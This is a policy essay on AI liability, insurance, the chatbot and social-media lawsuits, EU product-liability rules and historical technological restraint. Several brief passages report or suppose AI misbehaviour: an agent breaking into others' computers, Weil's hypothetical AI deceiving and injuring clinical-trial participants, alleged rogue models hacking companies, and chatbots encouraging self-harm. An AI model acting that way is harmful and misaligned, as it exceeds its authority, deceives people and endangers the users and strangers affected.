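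Companion chatbots are a more promising case if regulators focus on features they can test, such as time limits and notifications. Most teenagers use a few well-known services that a state can regulate. Some will find a worse, unregulated app, but limiting late-night notifications would give fewer of them a reason to look for one than banning all expressions of warmth would.

Stop controls and logs for AI agents come closest to meeting all the conditions. A company whose agent has broken into somebody else's computers wants to stop it and find out what happened, so it has little reason to switch to a product without those features. Stop controls and logs are therefore useful against accidents, including those before release if the rule covers a developer's own tests. They would do little against a criminal who runs a downloaded model and wants the attack to continue.

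## Would liability make AI companies hold back?

AI companies have changed how their chatbots treat teenagers after bereaved families sued. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company much less reason to prevent a catastrophe, because the company can't pay out more than it owns. The same is true of attacks that nobody can trace to the company's model, since no one could show it was responsible. Legal scholars have proposed ways to make liability deter catastrophes, but these depend on smaller accidents happening first.

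Under liability, the government decides who pays when something goes wrong, and the company works out which precautions are worth taking. The government doesn't decide how much AI people may use or how it should behave.

### How damages enter a release decision

Under a *negligence* rule, a company pays only for harm that results from its failure to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, it pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The law already treats people who use dynamite or keep tigers this way, and the law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that it should treat developers of frontier models the same way.

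*Product liability* falls between the two. A manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. But to prove that a design is defective, an American plaintiff usually has to show that a safer design was practical, or that the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Adam Raine's parents make the second argument about ChatGPT, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

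Courts often judge reasonable care by a rule from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand: a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a developer would earn $300 million from an AI agent that has a 5% chance of doing $10 billion of damage. Another month of testing would cost $50 million and cut the chance to 4%. The testing would prevent $100 million of expected harm, twice what it costs, so skipping it would be negligent. The table shows what the developer can expect to gain.

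| | Release now | Test, then release | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | +$300 million | +$250 million | 0 |
| Negligence | −$200 million | +$250 million | 0 |
| Strict liability | −$200 million | −$150 million | 0 |

A negligence rule gives this developer a reason to test the agent but not to hold it back, because a careful developer owes nothing for the remaining $400 million of expected harm. Strict liability would make the developer pay for that harm too, so it would not release the agent. Steven Shavell's 1980 paper *Strict Liability versus Negligence* makes the general point that both rules encourage care, but only strict liability also discourages people from doing too much of something that is risky even when done carefully.

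Canceling the release would still be a loss for society if customers would have gained more than $150 million beyond what they paid for the agent. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that governments should reward such benefits with subsidies rather than let developers leave other people to pay for the harm.

### Liability or regulation?

Shavell (1983) argues in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* that four considerations determine whether a government should rely on liability or on safety rules. The paper was published in a law journal in 1984 and became a standard article in the field.

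Liability works well if the company understands its product better than a regulator could, and AI developers usually do. Weil adds that a jury decides after something has failed, when everybody knows more, while a regulator has to guess beforehand. But developers don't know how likely a catastrophe is either. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, an optimistic developer expects to pay little in damages and so releases too much.

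*Ability to pay.* A leading developer can compensate a family or a hospital. It could not compensate a country.

Liability gives a developer less reason to hold back when victims are unlikely to trace the harm to its model and win in court. Parents who find chat logs on a child's phone know which company to sue, but a hospital whose files an attacker has encrypted will rarely learn which model, if any, helped to write the attack. If victims can trace the harm and win in only one case in 20, the developer expects to pay for just 5% of the harm. Economists usually recommend multiplying the damages by 20 in the cases that succeed, but American courts would be very unlikely to allow that routinely.

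Liability can cost less to administer than regulation, because courts become involved only after harm, while a regulator has to inspect careful and careless companies alike. But each case can be slow and expensive. The states that sued Meta in 2023 didn't get to trial until August 2026, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o while still facing lawsuits over it.

By these tests, liability works much better for a companion chatbot that harms a known customer than for an untraceable cyberattack or a catastrophe. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) finds that liability and regulation usually work best together, because regulators know too little to set the right standard for every company, and some companies can't pay damages or will escape suit. A government can therefore set a moderate minimum standard and use liability to make companies with unusually dangerous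 products go beyond it.

### Harm bigger than the company

Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only up to $1 billion on removing a risk that is worth $100 billion to remove. A company worth $1 trillion would have reason to spend up to $10 billion, which is still only a tenth of the expected harm.

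The company also has no financial reason to make a catastrophe smaller if it would go bankrupt anyway. Limiting the damage to $200 billion would reduce the expected harm to everyone else by $98 billion without saving the company's shareholders any money.

Weil proposes making the company pay before a catastrophe happens, in cases where one nearly happened. He imagines an AI system that is running a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. It injures 100 of them, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also concludes that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would award each victim $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000, so that the company pays for the risk it took as well as the injuries it caused.

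American law makes this difficult. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's award is 200 times the compensation. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change the requirement of malice or recklessness, and he points to some precedents for high multiples.

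The jury's estimate would also be very uncertain. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on such an estimate, even if nobody writes it down. That is true, but a regulator who gets it wrong can revise the rule for everyone, while two juries could reach very different figures for similar systems.

The award may also have to be larger than the company can pay. In Weil's example, $2 billion is the right amount only if a risky deployment always leads to a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If that happens one time in ten, the award has to be $20 billion to give the same incentive, and if it happens one time in a hundred, the award has to be $200 billion, which the $100 billion company can't pay. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if near misses are unlikely.

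A company might also learn to prevent the smaller harms that warn of a catastrophe without making the catastrophe less likely, for instance by training an agent to avoid small, embarrassing deceptions. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees this is a danger. He would tie punitive damages closely to how much preventing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk. Measuring that connection might be harder than estimating the risk itself.

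### What insurers will cover

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. Harvard College (2026) advertised a February talk where he was to present this as one of three parts of his framework, alongside strict liability and punitive damages. A developer could not release a model unless it found an insurer willing to cover it or raised enough money to cover the risk itself. Insurers would therefore act somewhat like a licensing authority, but with their own money at risk.

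Shavell (2005) found that compulsory insurance improves incentives to take care when the insurer can observe precautions and charge careful companies less. Otherwise, a company may take less care because the insurer will pay for accidents. An AI insurer would need tests that predict accidents, and neither insurers nor regulators have them.

Some insurers have been cautious so far about covering AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI-related claims, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that point. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use, began offering them optional exclusions for generative AI. But Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla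 began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from chatbot errors.

Insurers worry more about thousands of customers suffering the same failure of the same model on the same day than about one very large claim, which they could survive. That is because insurance depends on most policyholders not claiming at once.

The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks. That would pay for many individual lawsuits but only 0.003% of a $10 trillion catastrophe. If a law required AI companies to insure fully against catastrophes, insurers would probably refuse to sell the cover, and the law would in effect ban the AI it applied to.

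The United States limits liability for nuclear accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool, which together now cover about $16 billion. They owe nothing beyond that unless Congress decides otherwise. Weil opposes a similar limit for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers should keep bearing the risk of the worst outcomes.

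### Suits by families

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that one of its chatbots had encouraged him, and argued that the companies should be strictly liable when foreseeable use of their products harms minors, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech.

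The parties settled in January 2026, so the case won't produce a verdict or an appeals ruling that other courts could follow. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy) reports that the settlement included Google and Character.AI's two founders, and that the same defendants settled four other cases. According to Fortune (2026), the parties did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contained no admission of liability.

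The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, with claims including strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but didn't end them, Fortune (2025) reports. The family also says OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If so, that is strong evidence that a safer design was practical. OpenAI blames misuse of the product and relies on limits to its liability, as Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports.

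On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. It introduced parental controls the following month and ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors while Garcia and other families were suing it.

The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but both companies also faced critical press coverage, a federal inquiry and the prospect of new laws. New safeguards also don't always work well. Common Sense Media said in October 2026 that some protections in ChatGPT for Teens don't work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until they do, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). These changes added protections for teenagers but did not delay any frontier model.

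### The social media trials

Suits over social media are further along. American law broadly protects platforms from liability for what users post, so lawyers argued that the design of the apps had done the harm. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury accepted this argument and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said that years of constant use of Instagram and YouTube had caused her anxiety and depression, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July.

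New Mexico then won $942 million from Meta in two stages: about $375 million in civil fines, and $567 million that a judge ordered after likening the company to a polluting factory. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that Meta said it would appeal the judge's order, which also requires changes to its apps.

On August 26, eight days into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with nearly every other state. It agreed to limits for users under 18 that only a parent can lift. Some of these limits become stricter if Meta's competitors join in, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

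| | Meta alone | If YouTube and TikTok join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Overnight block | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |
| Payment to states over ten years | About $12 billion | About $18 billion |

The last 30% of the money also depends on YouTube and TikTok together paying the same amount, as Newsday (2026) reports. This serves Meta, which doesn't want teenagers to spend their third hour on TikTok. But the condition also addresses a weakness of lawsuits, which can make one company's product safer while its users move to a competitor's.

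The settlement requires design changes that courts will enforce. An independent auditor will check compliance, and most of the obligations last ten years, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Individuals and school districts can still sue. The states used a lawsuit to get much of what California required of chatbots by passing a law.

Meta's $18 billion settlement looks weaker as a financial deterrent. Spread over ten years, it comes to $1.8 billion a year, or about 0.9% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta's shares closed up about 1% on the day. Investors may simply have been relieved, because the case could have cost up to $1.4 trillion, according to an estimate mentioned in *Meta’s $18 Billion Settlement* (Cobb, 2026). Florida's attorney general refused to join and called the payments "peanuts". New Mexico's attorney general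 says the deal leaves out protections his state had already won at trial, according to *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026).

### Eight states against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They accuse it of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and say the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and coaches people to harm themselves or others. All but Arizona's are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

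OpenAI says it has built strong protections for children. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that the company also says teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. As in the trials of chatbot dependence, these figures can hide a minority in danger.

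These suits rely on consumer protection law, which avoids some of the difficulty of proving causation. A state generally has to prove that the company deceived people, not that a chatbot caused a particular death. But a company could deal with a deception claim by making more modest promises without changing the product.

Fortune reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of creating rogue models that hacked other companies, which would bring to court harm that happened before a model's release. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) says some of the demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that they are aligned with human values. Of all the demands in the lawsuits so far, this comes closest to making a developer hold back. But a state judge would have to decide whether a model is aligned, and researchers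 don't agree on how to tell. Developers also risk being sued for holding back, as in an antitrust case that chatbot subscribers filed in September.

### Users and strangers

Users choose the product and usually accept its terms. If they understood the risks, they would avoid dangerous chatbots or pay less for them, and companies would have a reason to make them safer even without liability, as Shavell explains in a survey of accident law. That argument is reasonable for an adult who knows that a chatbot makes mistakes, but very weak for a lonely 14-year-old or someone whose delusions the chatbot is reinforcing. Courts can also reduce damages when a user is partly to blame.

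The economic case for liability is strongest when an AI product harms someone who never agreed to its terms. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and then himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Any terms the man accepted could hardly count as his mother's consent, and her death is an externality that no customer would have paid to avoid.

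But strangers often have more trouble proving causation. A company that suffers a cyberattack would have to find out which model the attacker used and show that the attack would probably not have happened without it. The developer could reply that a rival's model would have worked just as well. Courts may also treat a deliberate crime as the criminal's responsibility alone, unless the developer could have foreseen it. Developers now publish test results showing that their models can write working attacks, so they would find it hard to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable.

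Legislators can remove this kind of liability too. In 2005 Congress protected gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their products.

Open-weight models make tracing even harder because the developer can't see who uses them. If someone has removed the safeguards, the developer can argue that the model was no longer its product. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of its Llama 4 model to build a bioweapon. But he sees no plausible case against Meta if Chinese developers learned from Llama 4 and the extra competition led OpenAI to rush out something dangerous. For this reason, he suggests that open models may need some direct regulation.

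American liability, like an American ban on publishing weights, would affect Amazon much more than Moonshot, so downloads could shift towards the developers that are hardest to sue.

### Europe's new rules

EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, whether people install it or use it online. People injured by a product can claim whether or not they used it. They have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent.

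The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Companies can't use their terms of service to escape liability. If a company is based outside the EU, the injured person can sue its importer or European representative.

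Some of the gaps matter a great deal for AI:

- Only individuals can claim, for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A company can't recover the cost of a cyberattack.
- A developer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence.
- Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity.
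- Damages only compensate. They don't include Weil's extra charge for a catastrophe that nearly happened.

It is also unclear when a chatbot's bad advice counts as a defect. The directive's preamble says information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's top court applied the same idea to an Austrian newspaper, which had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. It ruled that a reader who was hurt by following the advice couldn't claim under the old directive. A chatbot is software as well as a source of information, so courts could decide either way.

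A software company stays fully liable for a security defect even if a hacker's attack contributed to the harm. An injured person will therefore often find it easier to sue the maker of the flawed software than the maker of the AI that found the flaw. That gives software companies another reason to buy models that find flaws.

The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but dropped it in 2025. American scholars disagree about whether AI needs special rules. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the ordinary law of accidents and fraud is adequate, and that special statutes protect established companies and soon go out of date. Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, in *Against AI Half Measures*, want new duties of loyalty and care, with a right for individuals to sue. Weil relies on general principles but wants legislators to settle the rules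 early. A company's decisions depend on the damages it expects, and those would be hard to predict during the years courts would take to develop the law.

### Who pays in the end?

In November 1998 the largest American cigarette makers agreed to limit their advertising and to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years to settle claims for the cost of treating sick smokers. The leading companies immediately raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack, about a fifth of the retail price, so smokers, including those whose illnesses had led to the lawsuits, paid much of the settlement.

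The companies could do this because their annual payments depended on how many cigarettes they sold in future, which made the settlement work much like a tobacco tax. At an elasticity of −0.4, a 20% price rise cuts smoking by about 7%, so the settlement probably did protect health, but by making cigarettes more expensive rather than safer. States also passed laws requiring companies outside the deal to set money aside for each pack they sold, so that they couldn't simply undercut the companies that had settled.

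A fixed payment for past harm gives a company no new reason to raise its price, because it owes the money whether or not it makes another sale. Damages it expects to pay on future use do give it a reason. If OpenAI expected to lose $1 billion a year in lawsuits, the cost would be about 83 cents a year for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users. It could absorb that or add it to subscriptions without holding anything back. But if most of the claims came from one feature or one group of customers, dropping that feature or group could cost less than paying the damages, as Character.AI may have found with minors.

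## Can restraint last when voters, users and firms want the product?

Governments and scientists have held back some valuable technologies for decades, but mostly ones that ordinary people didn't use directly or could replace with something nearly as good. AI doesn't fit that pattern well, because more than a billion people use it and powerful companies sell it. Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI regulated, but few have had to give up anything for that regulation yet. Two laws that did take away something people used every day didn't hold up. Prohibition lasted less than 14 years, and the TikTok law went unenforced within days.

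### Three technologies that stalled

*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a catalogue by AI Impacts, lists cases in which people had strong reasons to pursue a technology and didn't. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has investigated three of these cases in detail, including geoengineering, here meaning spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet, and challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

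| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Billions to tens of billions of dollars a year, and thousands to tens of thousands of lives, in some countries | Safety rules, local protests, referendums |
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year worldwide by mid-century | Climate scientists' opposition, blocked experiments |
| Challenge trials for covid vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Medical ethics boards |

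The United States never banned nuclear power, but after 1978 no one began building a reactor that was eventually finished until 2013, when work started on two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) attributes this mainly to safety rules that grew stricter and sometimes changed during construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

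If American builders could match South Korea's construction costs, nuclear electricity might be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. Moving a fifth of American generation, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear would then save $16 billion and prevent about 20,000 deaths from air pollution each year. Replacing natural gas instead would save very little money and about 2,000 lives a year. Restraint explains only part of this loss, because high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also led utilities to cancel reactors.

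The evidence from Germany is firmer. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Angela Merkel's government decided to close every German reactor. AI Impacts cites a study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, who estimated that closing half of them added $1.6 billion in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths from air pollution each year. The benefit, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was worth $0.2 billion a year.

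Italian voters themselves rejected nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster. In 2011, 94% voted against a plan to bring it back. Both countries still had enough electricity. Households had higher bills and dirtier air, but few would have linked either to the loss of nuclear power.

Restraint on nuclear power is weakening now that demand for electricity is rising again. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner plans to restart, and in 2025 Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law. *The axis of US decline* cites a JPMorgan report that data centres' demand for power is improving the economic case for small reactors. AI may therefore help end one of the longest cases of technological restraint.

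Opponents of geoengineering stopped it at a much earlier stage. Until 2006 climate scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers a year on it. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, published an article on it, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. But since 2010 researchers have tried twice to run outdoor experiments and failed both times, according to AI Impacts. Governments won't use the method without evidence that it is safe, and opponents block the experiments that could provide that evidence.

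The trillions in the table are a benefit to the whole world, assuming geoengineering works and has only small side effects. AI Impacts puts the net gain to a single large country at around $10 billion a year, so any one government would be far less tempted. Private investors have since funded the technology, with the start-up Stardust raising $60 million in 2025 to develop it.

Challenge trials show how an institution can resist pressure even in an emergency. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that these trials could have sped up the licensing of covid vaccines by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. Ethics boards get the blame if a volunteer dies in a trial they approved, but not for deaths during a delay, so they will tend to say no whatever the benefits.

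### Do these cases carry over to AI?

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, expects social norms to carry over best to AI. An executive who built a reactor without permission would end their business career, and AI would be safer if people saw unauthorised development the same way. Korzekwa also thinks AI regulators could face the same lopsided incentives as ethics boards, although nobody has yet set up such a body for AI.

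Limits on use may also slow a technology's development. Builders normally learn to produce things more cheaply as they make more of them. American regulation interrupted that learning for nuclear reactors, so they stayed expensive and fewer utilities wanted them. AI developers also learn from their customers and reinvest the revenue, but they can make a good deal of progress by using their models internally.

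Korzekwa's biggest doubt is whether anyone was really tempted. Pfizer could not have collected the trillions of dollars that an earlier vaccine was worth to the world, and no power company earns money by preventing deaths from air pollution. AI companies charge their customers directly, so they can capture much more of the value and have more reason to resist a limit.

He also points out that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so a country that builds half as many has reduced its risk. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, restraint as strong as that on nuclear power would not be enough. France, for example, gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, and German voters could not prevent that.

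The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives a longer list of cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons known as "death dust", and the United States also dropped plans for nuclear-powered aircraft. For centuries, investors in England held back from building mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

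A sceptic can object that anyone who searches history for restraint will find some, and that a list of successes can't show how often restraint fails. Maas replies that the bias is mostly in the other direction, because people remember the weapons states built and forget the ones they didn't. Both can be right. Nobody has counted all the technologies people tried to stop, so the list shows that restraint is possible but not how likely it is.

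The list also includes projects that governments dropped because of cost or infighting, not danger, and Maas acknowledges that it can be hard to tell which reason mattered. Most of the examples are weapons or state projects, so giving them up did not take a product away from consumers. Maas notes that past restraint was easier when a technology took many steps to build and earned nothing along the way, or when a single institution controlled it. AI, by contrast, earns money at every step, and many companies develop it.

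A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, which argues from such precedents, objects that historical analogy can't anticipate unprecedented change. The commenter's example is surveillance, which they say is getting much cheaper. If so, governments may soon be able to enforce limits that they couldn't have enforced in the past, though everyone would have less privacy.

### Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

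Leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are closer to AI in that hundreds of millions of people used them. Lead was a cheap way to stop engines knocking. CFCs cooled refrigerators and propelled hairspray. Governments phased out both, and most customers hardly noticed because they could buy substitutes.

| | Leaded petrol in the United States | CFCs in rich countries |
|---|---|---|
| First limits | 1973 | 1978 (American ban on most aerosol uses) |
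| End of ordinary sales | 1996, for road vehicles | End of 1995 |
| Substitute | Unleaded petrol | Other coolants and propellants |
| Main instrument | Limits on lead per gallon | Treaty limits on production |
| Industry allies | Carmakers | DuPont, from 1986 |

American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters to most new cars in 1975 to meet pollution standards. Lead ruins the converters, so a powerful industry had a reason to want unleaded fuel. Ethyl, the leading maker of lead additives, sued to stop the limits on lead and lost in 1976.

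Drivers were less cooperative. Unleaded petrol cost a few cents more per gallon, and in the early 1980s more than one in ten owners of cars that needed it used leaded fuel anyway. The Environmental Protection Agency then cut the amount of lead it allowed refiners to use from 1.1 grams per gallon in mid-1985 to 0.1 grams in January 1986. Refiners who cut faster could sell their unused allowance to slower ones. Britain instead taxed unleaded petrol less than leaded from 1987, then ended general sales of leaded petrol in 2000.

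The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and around 1990, partly because manufacturers also stopped using lead solder in food cans. The rest of the world took much longer to give up leaded petrol, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021.

The ozone treaty moved faster. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required them to phase out these CFCs completely by the end of 1995 and gave developing countries until 2010.

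DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had fought earlier limits but supported international ones in 1986. In 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. It expected to sell the substitutes, and a treaty would stop rivals from undercutting it with CFCs. An American tax on CFCs also helped. It began at $1.37 a pound in 1990, more than the common CFCs had cost before the tax, and reached $5.35 in 1995. But the tax also made smuggling profitable, and some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

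AI's nearest equivalent to unleaded petrol is a model with its dangerous abilities filtered out, such as Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which most customers can accept without much complaint. A rule that slowed the improvement of all models would leave customers with no such substitute, because it would delay the capabilities that programmers and other users want.

### What Americans say and what they do

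Pew Research Center surveys found that the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. The share who had ever used ChatGPT also rose, from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules.

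People can use a product and want it regulated without contradicting themselves, as most drivers do with cars. Some may use AI only because others do, and would welcome a rule that applied to everyone. But "more slowly" is an easy answer to give in a survey. None of these questions was about losing a tool people use at work or paying twice as much for it. Americans wanted safer cars too, but many objected when their cars wouldn't start unless they fastened their seat belts.

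Opposition to AI also comes from local campaigns, as early opposition to nuclear power did. In the early 1960s, residents of Bodega Bay in California stopped a planned reactor, and local protests like theirs grew into national organisations. City Journal describes an increasingly organised, bipartisan movement against AI and a protest that ended plans for a data centre in New Brunswick, New Jersey. Residents who object to noise or electricity bills may care little about cyberattacks, but they can still slow the growth of computing power. Developers can build elsewhere, though, unless enough towns refuse.

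### Money, lobbying and state laws

Supporters of lighter regulation set up a political fund, Leading the Future, in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta started its own funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, so the industry was funding both sides of the midterm campaign.

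The results of such races are poor evidence of what voters think about AI, because the advertisements are often about something else. Leading the Future made an early target of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law, but its advertisements attacked his past work for the data company Palantir. The cryptocurrency industry took the same approach in 2024, when it spent about $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, with advertisements that didn't mention cryptocurrency. Other legislators could see that the industry might also spend against them if they opposed it.

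Most binding American rules on AI come from the states, and federal politicians have tried several times to block them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. A federal law could override state laws more securely, but it would need support from people who want strong rules. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media told Axios that a weak federal law that also overrides state laws would be "a nonstarter".

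Colorado gave up its own AI rule voluntarily. In May 2024 it passed the first broad state law on AI, which required developers and businesses to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it but publicly expressed misgivings. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 after companies complained about the cost, then replaced it before it took effect. Businesses knew what the law would cost them, while nobody yet had a benefit from it to defend. Companies can use a long delay before a rule begins to campaign against it as well as to prepare for it.

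Companies can also help write the rules. NPR has reported on Google's role in drafting state chatbot laws, and Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes near-identical bills in six states. Small differences in wording can change who is protected. Arizona's version applies its rules for children only to account holders who are minors, so a child who uses a free chatbot without an account may get no protection. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, has its own objections to such provisions.

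Google's *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* calls for a federal law that would require disclaimers that chatbots aren't sentient and procedures for conversations about self-harm, and would ban gamified rewards. These rules are much lighter than New York's list of twelve forbidden features. Google also wants a special regulator for the most advanced models but would leave most other harms to existing law, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm*.

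A company's support for a rule doesn't prove that the rule is weak. DuPont's support made the ozone treaty much easier to pass, but DuPont also accepted an end date for its product. States had passed four new chatbot laws by the spring of 2026, according to Pluribus News' *Lawmakers weigh how best to safeguard kids on chatbots*, but a law that leaves a company's main product unchanged may last for decades without restraining much.

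### The subscribers who sued over a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly welcomed the idea the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued all four companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say a slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less, and they want to represent every paying subscriber in the country.

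The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain competition. A company may slow down on its own for any reason, and the plaintiffs don't object to that. They argue that competitors may not agree with each other to slow down. If every carmaker promised the others not to improve its engines, buyers could no longer leave a slow carmaker for one that was improving faster.

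Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' statements as acceptance, with no leaked emails as evidence. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, which the plaintiffs cite as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. OpenAI's Sam Altman then said there was no need to wait for an exemption, and a colleague of his confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks.

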